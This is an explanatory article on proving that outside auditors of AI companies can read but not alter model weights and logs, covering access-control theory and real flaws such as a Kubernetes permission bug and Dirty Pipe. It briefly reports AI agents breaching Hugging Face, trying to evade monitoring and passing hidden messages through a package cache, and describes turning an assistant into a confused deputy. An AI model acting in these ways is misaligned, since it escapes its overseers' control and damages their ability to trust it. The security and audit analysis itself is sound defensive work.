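# Verifying that external auditors can read but never write to model weights and logs

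## What outside auditors are given to read, and why writing matters

Read-only access lets an external auditor examine an AI company's models and records but not change them. An external auditor is any person or organisation outside the company that does this work, along with any AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) it uses to do it. Until recently, outside testers mostly studied models by sending prompts through an external interface and examining the answers. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Auditors now expect to open files that customers never access, such as copies of a model saved partway through training and records of what the company's own AI agents have done. An account that can open a file can often overwrite it too, so anyone who relies on the audit needs some reason to believe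 that the auditor could not have done so.

### Weights, checkpoints and logs

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on any input and record its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Activations can reveal information that the answers conceal. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send prompts through an API did not.

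How much the weights help depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far into the target model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. In one task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the network had to tell whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. Access to the model's interior was decisive, and the early layers helped most. For measuring a fairness gap between two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the interior. Small classifiers are very different from frontier models, but it is plausible that weights matter most to an auditor who suspects that somebody is hiding something.

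A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. Auditors can compare a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared. If an early checkpoint answers honestly and a later one deceives, training between the two taught the model to deceive, and the auditor knows which training data to examine. Auditors do not always get the checkpoint files. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it accessed the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API. Sending prompts through an API does not change a model's weights.

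Logs are stored records of what models, users and systems did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) lists incident logs and agent transcripts among the internal records that a company can share with evaluators. A transcript shows, step by step, the instructions an agent received and the actions it took. Auditors can test the weights to learn what a model would do in a staged situation, but they need the logs to check a company's claim that its models have never tried to evade its monitoring.

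People now use AI agents to help read such records. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", Mother Jones reported. They rated those agents well below human researchers in judgment and reliability. Error-prone software may therefore issue most of the commands under an auditor's account, and a mistaken command can overwrite a file just as a malicious one can.

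### Accounts, permissions, policies and hashes

An account is an identity under which a person or program makes requests to a computer system. A permission allows an account to do one kind of thing to one set of data, such as reading, adding, overwriting or deleting the files in a folder. Administrators write permissions as rules, which together make up a policy. Access control software checks each request against the policy and either carries it out or refuses it. For an audit, a company might create an account named auditor-1 and a policy whose only rule allows that account to read everything in the checkpoint store. If the system refuses any request that no rule allows, auditor-1 can open a checkpoint but gets an error when it tries to save one.

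Permissions interact. Accounts often get permissions through a group, so an administrator who gives the group new rights also gives them to every auditor in it. Programs also run under their own accounts. Suppose auditor-1 may submit jobs to a computing cluster, and the cluster runs all jobs under an account that can write to the checkpoint store. Auditor-1 can then submit a job that overwrites a file there, without ever having held write permission. A write path is any sequence of actions available to the auditor that ends with the protected data changed. An account that can edit the policy also has a write path, because it can grant itself write permission.

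A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it can be used to check whether the data has changed. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes, and in practice any change to the input gives a different result. If the company and the auditor compute a checkpoint's hash before and after the audit and the two match, the file is the same as it was. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not who changed it or when. The method suits checkpoints because there is little reason to alter them once training has saved them. A live log's hash changes with every new entry, so the comparison works only on a section of the log that is closed to new entries.

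### Access levels and the risk of tampering

A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has tried to sort auditors' access by the risks it brings. Its May 2026 report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project.

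The report uses three access levels from an earlier paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. At AL1 (black-box access), the evaluator can query the model, see its outputs and read basic documentation. AL2 (grey-box access) adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. AL3 (white-box access) gives full access to the weights, architecture, activations and training data, along with documents such as internal evaluation findings.

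The access level alone does not determine whether an auditor can write. Fine-tuning changes weights, so AL2 can already include a form of writing, and AL3 covers both full reading and full writing. Hurel and colleagues address this by splitting "Model Internals" into read access, which lets an evaluator inspect activations, weights and architecture, and write access, which lets the evaluator modify activations, weights and safety controls. An auditor who needs to fine-tune can do so on a copy without changing the original, so anyone promising read-only access has to specify which data the auditor cannot change.

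The report's matrix rates each type of access against eight risks. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table below gives the ratings for both kinds of access to model internals and for access to the computers that run the model.

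| Risk | Model internals (read) | Model internals (write) | Compute and inference infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | N/A | Low |
| Model manipulation | N/A | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | Medium |
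| Credential compromise (misuse of an evaluator's stolen login) | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence (access that outlives the audit) | N/A | High | High |

Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by planting a backdoor or removing a safety control. The matrix marks it "N/A" for read access and high for write access. The "N/A" follows from the row's name, since someone who can only read cannot alter the model, and is not based on a trial of read-only accounts. The read-access ratings therefore hold only if the account cannot write. If an auditor's account has a write path that nobody noticed, the write-access ratings apply, even if the contract calls the account read-only.

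Auditors who run experiments on a model need computers to run them on. The matrix's infrastructure column rates manipulation as a medium risk for that kind of access, because tampering with the software that serves a model can alter its behaviour. An auditor with read access to the weights and a place to run code falls under two columns, and "N/A" applies to only one of them.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and the evidence behind the manipulation ratings comes from cases other than audits. Their main example is WormGPT, a tool for criminals made by fine-tuning an openly available model. They describe no case of an evaluator altering a company's model. The matrix has no row for logs, so it does not rate the risk that an auditor changes a record. The report's table of recommended controls covers the other seven risks but has no entry for model manipulation. The nearest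 items are sandboxed fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks, and the principle of least privilege (giving each account only the permissions it needs), listed under stolen credentials.

A write block does not prevent theft, because an auditor who can read the weights may be able to copy them. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

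### What auditors get in late 2026

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to name a partner. On 18 September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as working inside the company with "access comparable to an employee's", observing models during training and speaking directly to staff. It added that many details were still open and that no standards yet existed for what information such evaluators should have.

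OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the post as saying that assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the terms for each assessor. Transluce, one of the four, has published its own account, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

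| Assessor | Task | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records for that run |
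| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, safety documentation |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |

On paper, all of this is reading, though Goodfire's task comes close to writing. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, so its work should lead to changes in the weights even if OpenAI's staff make them. Transluce's staff may use some of their own tools and evaluations on the models they examine. They will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI decides on any request for further access. The terms that Transluce lists cover payment, staff approval, redaction and the handling of disagreements in some detail,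 but contain no clause on write permissions.

The public argument over these terms has been about how little the auditors may see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

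Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. This is meant to prevent leaks, but an observer might also notice an auditor trying to change something.

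METR argued in October that outside experimenters should, if possible, get roughly the same access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee who works on similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, uses this argument to criticize OpenAI's terms. An employee who works on such questions launches training jobs, edits code and saves results, and so has many write permissions. The closer auditors come to the access they ask for, the harder it is to show that they could only read, a problem that neither side in these disputes has made much of. GovAI's summary of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company allows deeper access under stronger security controls than testing from outside.

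Anthropic has also tried keeping outsiders away from the data altogether, which leaves them little chance of altering the logs. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran in the spring, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied about 250,000 conversations with its model Claude. A researcher wrote a question, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered it for every conversation. The company's software grouped the answers into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and their percentages, not the conversations.

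This arrangement prevented the outside researchers from checking the results against the original conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. The researchers had to test their questions on a public dataset of chats that skews towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there did not work properly on the real data. Anthropic also altered or removed under 5 per cent of the categories in each study because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. These limits may be tolerable in a study of how people use Claude, but an auditor who wants to know whether a particular agent disabled a particular monitor has to read the transcript.

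### Who needs the guarantee

The company has the most obvious reason to want assurance that auditors cannot write to its model. Hurel and colleagues list unauthorised manipulation, including poisoning attacks that degrade a model's performance and safety, among the reasons AI companies hesitate to give outsiders access. Unlike a jailbreak, which tricks a model into ignoring its safety training for one session, a change to the weights persists, so every later user gets the altered model. If the company continues training from an altered checkpoint, later models may inherit the change.

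Auditors need proof of read-only access to protect themselves. Suppose an assessor reports a log entry in which an agent tried to switch off a monitor. The company could reply that the assessor's own software produced the entry, and without that proof the assessor could only deny it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have already questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Faculty could be criticized because Anthropic does pay for its work directly. Proof that neither auditor could have altered the data would not settle concerns about ties or money, but it would answer an accusation of tampering.

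The public is in the weakest position, because it sees neither the weights nor the logs. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public therefore gets a filtered account, whose value depends partly on whether someone with more authority could check it against unaltered originals. A court case could well prompt such a check. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Logs that an auditor reads this winter may become evidence in a similar case.

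For the public, though, preventing the auditor from writing solves only part of the problem, because the company that owns the systems can still change what they hold, both before and after the auditor arrives. The manipulation task in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues concerns this possibility, with an audited party handing over something other than the model's real response. Guaranteed read-only access lets the public rule out the auditor as the source of an alteration, but other checks are needed for the company's own conduct.

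## What "can read but never write" means

Suppose auditor-1 can read checkpoints and also edit a script that turns evaluation results into a weekly report. A service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) runs the script every Friday night. The account saves the reports in the same store as the checkpoints, so the company has let it write to every file there. If the auditor adds a line to the script that overwrites a checkpoint, the service account will run that line on Friday. As with the job submitted to a cluster, auditor-1 needs no permission to write to the store, and the access control software enforces every rule correctly.

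The company could truthfully say that this auditor has no write permission for the checkpoint, but the auditor still has a write path, because an edit it is allowed to make, followed by a scheduled run, changes the checkpoint. A company might also make the stronger promise that nothing the auditor does affects the data. "Read-only" could mean any of these three claims, and each needs different evidence.

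### Permission, path and effect

Write permission is the easiest to check. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe access control as a matrix with a row for each account or program and a column for each file. The cell P(s, o) lists the rights that account s has over file o. Auditor-1 has no write permission if

write ∉ P(auditor-1, checkpoint),

which an administrator can confirm by looking at one cell. The cell may not stay the same, though. Harrison and colleagues give the example of an account that reads a file indirectly, through another account that has the right to read it. Their command enters the read right in the matrix and deletes it again before finishing. The matrix looks the same afterwards, but a real program would have copied the data in between, so they count the command as a leak. A write right that lasted a few seconds could ruin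 a checkpoint in the same way.

To define a write path, picture a graph with a point for every state the system could be in. A state includes the contents of every file and the policy in force. An arrow runs from one state to another if an allowed action turns the one into the other. The actions are the auditor's own, plus those of programs, such as the service account, that run without anyone deciding anything further. Let Reach(q₀) be the set of states that one can get to from the starting state q₀ by following arrows, and W(q) the contents of the checkpoint in state q. The auditor has no write path if

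W(q) = W(q₀) for every q in Reach(q₀).

In the example, one arrow leads to a state with an altered script, and the next leads to a state with an altered checkpoint.

The answer depends on whose actions the graph includes. If it includes those of engineers who are allowed to replace the checkpoint, a path always exists. Harrison and colleagues advise removing "reliable" subjects, those the owner trusts not to pass on a right, from the matrix before asking whether that right can leak. It is reasonable to remove an engineer on these grounds, but removing the service account would be a mistake, however much the company trusts whoever set it up, because the account runs whatever the auditor puts in the script.

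The claim that the auditor has no effect on the data has a standard definition, called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat a system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands, and that shows each user some output in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has run w from its initial state. Let w − G be the same sequence without the commands issued by members of a group G. Then G does not interfere with u if

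view(u, w) = view(u, w − G) for every w.

For an audit, G contains only auditor-1, and u is a checker who sees only the checkpoint. The definition requires that the checker always sees what they would have seen if the auditor had never issued a command. The report script fails this test because, without the auditor's edit, the service account would have run the original script and the checkpoint would have survived.

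Noninterference works better for a system in use because engineers can keep replacing checkpoints. Their commands appear in the histories both with and without the auditor, so only the auditor's contribution counts. Noninterference also covers harms that don't change existing files. If the auditor fills a shared disk with notes and a training run then fails to save its next checkpoint, no stored file has changed, but a checker who asks for the latest checkpoint gets an older one than they would have without the auditor.

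Persuasion does not count as interference, because the definition holds everyone else's commands fixed. If OpenAI's researchers read Goodfire's findings and decide to retrain a model, the retraining commands are their own. But if an engineer approves a change that the auditor submitted, removing the auditor's commands leaves nothing to approve and changes the outcome, so the 1982 definition treats even a carefully reviewed edit as interference. John Rushby's 1992 report for SRI International deals with the kind of policy that would allow such an edit, where information may pass from auditor to engineer and from engineer to checkpoint, but not directly from auditor to checkpoint. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, regards Rushby's report as the accepted extension of Goguen and Meseguer's idea.

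### Biba's integrity model

Noninterference describes an outcome, and Biba's 1977 integrity model, which was meant for US military computers, gives rules for achieving something close to it. Administrators give every account and every file an integrity level. Under the strict version of the rules, an account may read only files at its own level or above and write only to files at its own level or below. An auditor with a low level can therefore read a checkpoint with a high level but cannot write to it.

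These rules also stop the attack through the report script. Auditor-1 can edit the script, so the script's level must be low. The service account can write to the checkpoint, so its level must be high, and it therefore cannot read the script. The same reasoning works for longer chains. Each account can read only files at or above its own level and write only to files at or below it, so information can never move from a low file to a high one, however many accounts handle it.

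Biba's model has looser versions, and one of them would allow the attack. The "ring" policy keeps levels fixed and lets accounts read anything, so the system checks only direct writes. The service account could read the altered script and then overwrite the checkpoint. The "low-water mark" policy lowers an account's level to that of the lowest-level file it has read. The service account could run the script but would then lose its right to write to the checkpoint until a restart. A company that says it follows Biba's model needs to say which version it uses.

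Strict integrity restricts ordinary operations, because high-level programs cannot read anything that low-level users produce. A server that answers an auditor's prompts has to read those prompts, so it must run at a low level and have no write access to the stored weights. This matters little for the server, which only needs to read the weights. The rule would seriously hinder a program that both collects feedback from outsiders and updates the model.

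### Which data the promise covers

Weights exist in several places at once. The stored checkpoint is a file, but the computers that serve a model load a copy of the weights into memory and use that copy to answer users. Altering the copy in memory changes the answers until the next restart but leaves the file and its hash unchanged. A promise that covers only the file therefore doesn't rule out this kind of change.

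Checking that existing files are unchanged also doesn't cover checkpoints that training has not yet saved. An auditor who could edit the training data or settings could change later checkpoints while leaving every existing file intact. This matters in practice because Anthropic expects its embedded evaluators to observe models during training. A promise about later checkpoints has to be one of noninterference: training would have produced the same weights if the auditor had never logged in. Goguen and Meseguer's machine always does the same thing when given the same commands, but large training runs often don't, because small differences in timing can change how numbers are rounded. Running the training again without the auditor would therefore not settle whether the auditor had affected the weights, even if someone were willing to pay for it.

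Logs raise a different problem because they are supposed to grow. An auditor might edit, delete or append an entry. If the log at the end of the audit begins with the same entries it held at the start, in the same order, then nobody has edited or deleted those entries. Appending can do just as much damage, because an auditor could invent an incident even in append-only storage. The promise for logs should therefore rule out all three kinds of write and require that every new entry would have appeared without the auditor.

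### Records of reading, and copies made to be changed

Taken literally, the promise that an auditor will never write to logs is one a careful company will always break, because it should record every file the auditor opens, and opening a file triggers that record. The simplest solution is to keep these records in an access log separate from the logs under audit, and to state openly that, as an exception, each read adds one entry to it, in which the system fills in the account, file and time. If the entry also includes text that the auditor chose, such as a search query, the auditor can put their own words in a company record, and an AI agent that later reads the record might act on them. An auditor who needs to inspect the access log can work from a copy that ends at a stated time, because each read of the live log would add another entry.

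Auditors who need to fine-tune a model, or alter its activations to see how its answers change, can work on a disposable copy. The company gives them full rights over the copy and deletes it afterwards. The read-only promise then applies to the original, and a hash can show that the copy matched it at the start.

A disposable copy protects the original only if it is a separate file, not a second name for the same one. The account that makes the copy should be able to read the original but not write to it, since otherwise the copying job could change the original. Other systems should not read from the copy. If a deployment program always picks the newest checkpoint in a folder, a fine-tuned copy left there could reach customers even though the original is unchanged. Auditors who alter activations should also use a separate running copy of the model. The alterations disappear when the computation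 ends, but on a shared server they could change other people's answers.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no single program can determine, for every access control system, whether an account could ever gain a given right.

In their model, a system has a finite list of rights and a finite list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells of the matrix. If they all are, the command carries out a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects (accounts or running programs) and objects such as files. Commands contain no loops or branches. The starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands enters that right in a cell that did not hold it.

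The proof shows that even such simple commands can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned at one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes there, which state it enters next and whether the head moves one cell left or right. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

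Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell by a subject. Subject s₁ owns s₂, s₂ owns s₃ and so on, which records the order of the cells. Each cell's symbol is a right that its subject holds over itself. The subject at the head's position also holds a right named after the machine's current state, and the last subject holds a right called "end". Suppose the tape contains W, X, Y, Z, the head is at the second cell and the machine is in state q. If the machine's rule here is to write Y, go into state p and move left, one command makes the following change.

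| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | W, p |
| s₂ | X, q | Y |
| s₃ | Y | Y |
| s₄ | Z, end | Z, end |

The command first checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ holds both q and X, so it can run only when the machine would take that step. When the head moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject as a blank cell. At most one command can run at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

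In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a small gap in the proof. If the machine starts in its final state, no command runs and nothing leaks, but checking for that case first closes the gap. They also object to Harrison and colleagues' definition of safety, under which a system is unsafe if a right can appear anywhere new in the matrix. By that standard, an auditor who gets write access to a disposable copy has caused a leak. Tripunitara and Li consider narrower versions, including whether a particular subject can gain a particular right over a particular object. A company needs to know this about auditor-1 and the original checkpoint, but they show that this version is also undecidable in general.

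The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a result about programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, yet language designers can write a particular grammar and prove that it has no such sentence. However, even for some individual access control systems, no algorithm can correctly tell for every starting matrix whether the system is safe. A company that wants a proof should choose a system simple enough to allow one.

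### Cases that an algorithm can decide

Restricting what commands can do sometimes makes the problem solvable. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Safety Analysis in HRU*, list the main results for the 1976 model. The last row of the table below covers take-grant, a separate model with its own fixed rules.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide safety? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Undecidable |
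| No command deletes or destroys anything | No | Undecidable, even if each command tests at most two conditions |
| No command creates anything | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes | coNP-complete |
| Take-grant rules only | Yes | Linear time |

Without creation, the matrix cannot grow, so an algorithm could in principle check every possible matrix. A system with 10 subjects, 100 objects and 4 rights has 4,000 entries that can each be present or absent, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ different matrices. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the input. Harrison and colleagues think solving it probably takes exponential time. A cap on the number of accounts and files therefore makes the question decidable, but it can still be hard to answer.

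If each command performs only one operation, the search is much shorter. Harrison and colleagues argue that the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak has at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands, where g is the number of rights, S the number of subjects and O the number of objects. For the system just described, that is 4,445. Tripunitara and Li found that Harrison and colleagues had overlooked the case where an account holds a right, loses it and regains it, and they supplied a corrected proof. The original argument holds for a right that the account lacks at the start.

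Even with this restriction, proving that a system is safe is harder than proving that it leaks. Anyone who finds a leak can demonstrate it by listing the commands, but Harrison and colleagues think it likely that some safe systems have no short proof of safety. They also admit that the restriction is unrealistic, because a single command could not both create a file and make its creator the owner.

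The take-grant model is more useful. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) notes that people kept breaking into supposedly secure systems within hours, and attributes this to informal arguments that missed how simple protection rules interact. Take-grant represents a system as a graph whose vertices are subjects and objects and whose edges carry rights. An account with the "take" right over another vertex can copy any right that vertex holds. An account with the "grant" right over another vertex can give it any right the account holds. Accounts can also create new vertices and remove their own rights.

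*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) shows that even these few rules have surprising consequences. Suppose an engineer who can write to the checkpoint has the take right over auditor-1, perhaps to supervise the account. Auditor-1 can gain write access through this arrangement, even though it seems to let rights flow only towards the engineer. First, auditor-1 creates a new folder with take and grant rights over it. The engineer then takes the grant right over the folder from auditor-1 and uses it to give the folder the right to write to the checkpoint. Finally, auditor-1 takes that right from the folder. The engineer has to cooperate, or be tricked into cooperating, but no rule prevents the transfer.

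Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, examines when an account can gain a right that its original holders refuse to grant. The account can steal the right exactly when it can obtain the take right over someone who holds it. The holders may still help by accident if they grant other rights that the account can use. In a modern system, permission to act as another account works much like a take right, so an auditor's account should have no way to obtain that permission over any account that can write to the weights.

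A program can check whether a right can spread from one vertex to another, even though accounts may create any number of new vertices, and the check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. To find every possible transfer at once, a company can compute what Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, call the closure, a graph that includes every right and information flow the rules allow. Computing the closure takes time that grows at most with the fourth power of the number of vertices.

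A search for rights alone would miss the attack route through the report script. Auditor-1 can write to the script, and the service account can read the script and write to the checkpoint. But nobody in the example has a take or grant right, so auditor-1 can never acquire the right to write to the checkpoint. Bishop uses further rules to follow information instead of rights. Under these rules, information can pass from auditor-1 to the service account through the script, and then into the checkpoint. The attack uses this route, and a program can also search for such routes in linear time.

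The search is cautious because Bishop assumes that information has flowed wherever it could. It would flag the script even if the service account treated it as plain text and never ran it. Goguen and Meseguer complained that analyses of information flow leave people to examine many cases that cannot occur. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write to a given file, so analyzing what each script does would not always settle the question. For a read-only guarantee, a false alarm that an engineer has to investigate is usually better than a missed path.

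An ordinary auditor's account should be one of the easier cases. If auditor-1 cannot create accounts, change the policy or pass on rights, and the company freezes the policy during the audit, the matrix stays fixed. Checking for write permission then takes one lookup, and what remains is to search for chains of reads and writes like the one through the report script. Disposable copies add vertices to the graph, but the take-grant results show that creation alone does not make the problem undecidable. The problem becomes hard again when software can create accounts and hand out rights under complicated conditions, such as to give each new computing job temporary access to the data it needs. A company can keep such software away from the protected weights and logs during an audit, which makes the problem much smaller for automated policy analysis.

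## Ways to block writing, and how reading has still changed data

A company can block an auditor's writes through the account policy, the file system, the model's file format, the storage service or the network. It can also give the auditor a copy, or run the auditor's code inside a protected part of a processor. Each method blocks only some ways of writing, and each has documented failures. In several of them, an account or program with read-only permission changed data.

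### Cloud account policies

In a cloud service, an account usually gets its permissions from a role, a named set of permissions such as "log reader". The provider's software refuses any request that the role does not cover. The company has to trust the administrators who write the roles and the software that classifies each request as a read or a write. Roles rule out very little audit work, because an administrator can let an auditor fine-tune a model in one folder and only read in another.

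That decision between read and write went wrong in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on large groups of computers. Kubernetes runs each program in a container, which isolates it from the others. On every computer in the group, a program called the kubelet starts the containers and reports on them. Administrators often give monitoring tools a permission called nodes/proxy, limited to "get" requests, so the tools can collect measurements and logs from the kubelet. In early 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton reported that an account with only this permission could run commands in any container on the computers it could reach.

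Kubernetes (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between two sets of rules. The kubelet checked permissions based on how the connection opened, and one type of connection always opens like a read, even if it later carries commands. The kubelet did not check again before running them. An auditor given such a role to read a training cluster's logs could therefore have run commands inside the program that saves checkpoints. The commands also aren't logged, so the company might have found no record of them afterwards.

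Helton counted 69 affected Helm charts (ready-made installation packages for Kubernetes). The Kubernetes project at first closed the report because it considered the behaviour intended. Version 1.36, released in April 2026, made a set of narrower permissions generally available, including one that covers only measurements. But the old permission still works, because removing it would break existing tools, so a company that upgrades is no safer until somebody finds the old grants and replaces them. Roles that expire when the audit ends would help, and Hurel and colleagues include time-bound access among the principles behind their recommended controls.

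An auditor with a read-only role can still gain write access by reading secrets. Configuration files and logs sometimes contain passwords or access keys, and if one of those belongs to an account that can overwrite checkpoints, the auditor can log in as that account. The graph searches described in the previous section would catch this only if somebody had marked which files contain keys.

### The confused deputy

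A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the user it acts for, and that the user can steer into misusing them. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

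The access control software had followed its rules. The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in the folder. Nothing checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file, because the request came from the compiler.

The report script in the previous section worked in a similar way, except that the auditor could edit the code that the service account ran, while Hardy's user supplied only a file name. A company that forbids auditors to edit scripts therefore still has to examine every file name, setting and search term that they can pass to a program with more rights than their own. The Kubernetes flaw was similar, since the kubelet used its own rights to run commands for accounts that were meant only to read.

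Hardy proposed that the user hand over the right to write to a file along with its name. Under this approach, called capability-based security, the compiler would use the user's right to write the debugging output and its own right to write the statistics. An auditor with no right to write to a checkpoint would have no such right to hand over. A cruder remedy is to run everything the auditor starts under an account with no more rights than the auditor has. That rules out some convenient tools, such as a shared job scheduler that saves its results in the company's main store.

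AI agents are unusually easy to turn into confused deputies. Suppose a company gives auditors an assistant that answers questions about training runs and uses an engineer's account, which can write to the weights. An auditor can then ask the assistant in ordinary language to change the weights, and the only barrier is the assistant's judgment about which instructions to follow. Giving the assistant a read-only account would be much safer.

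### Read-only file systems and the side effects of reading

A file system organises the data on a disk into files and folders. The operating system must mount it, or attach it to the computer, before anyone can use it. If an administrator mounts it as read-only, the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks every account on that machine from writing to its files. The block covers service accounts as well as the auditor's, so it stops writes that an account policy might miss.

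The company has to trust the kernel and anyone allowed to remount the disk with write access. The auditor can't save results beside the data, but can save them on a separate disk. The block also covers only one machine. If checkpoints are on network storage, a job on another computer that has mounted that storage with write access can still overwrite them.

Mounting a disk as read-only can cause a write. Many file systems keep a journal, which lists changes that are about to happen so that the system can recover if it loses power partway through. The next time a computer mounts the disk, it replays the journal to finish those changes. The Linux manual page for the mount command warns that two common file systems, ext3 and ext4, do this even when the administrator has asked for a read-only mount. The replay is harmless to most users and may leave every file looking the same, but it changes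 the data on the disk and therefore the hash of the whole disk. Someone comparing hashes could mistake this for tampering. Administrators can prevent these writes by turning replay off or setting the entire device to refuse writes, and criminal investigators use hardware write blockers for the same reason.

On an ordinary mount, opening a file can update its recorded time of last access, though not its contents. Linux has limited these updates by default since 2009, but it still makes some of them. An auditor who opens a log today could therefore erase the evidence an investigator needs to tell whether an engineer opened it last month.

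Servers can also store data when a user only fetches something. In July 2026, AI agents with only the permissions needed to install software packages left messages for one another in a package cache, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Flaws in the kernel are more serious because the kernel enforces read-only mounts. In March 2022 Max Kellermann, a software developer, disclosed a Linux flaw he called Dirty Pipe. It let a program overwrite parts of files it was only permitted to read, including files on read-only mounts. The flaw had entered Linux in 2020, and maintainers issued fixes shortly before the disclosure. Kellermann found it while investigating a customer's complaint about damaged web server logs, which a service had accidentally corrupted while reading them to package them for download.

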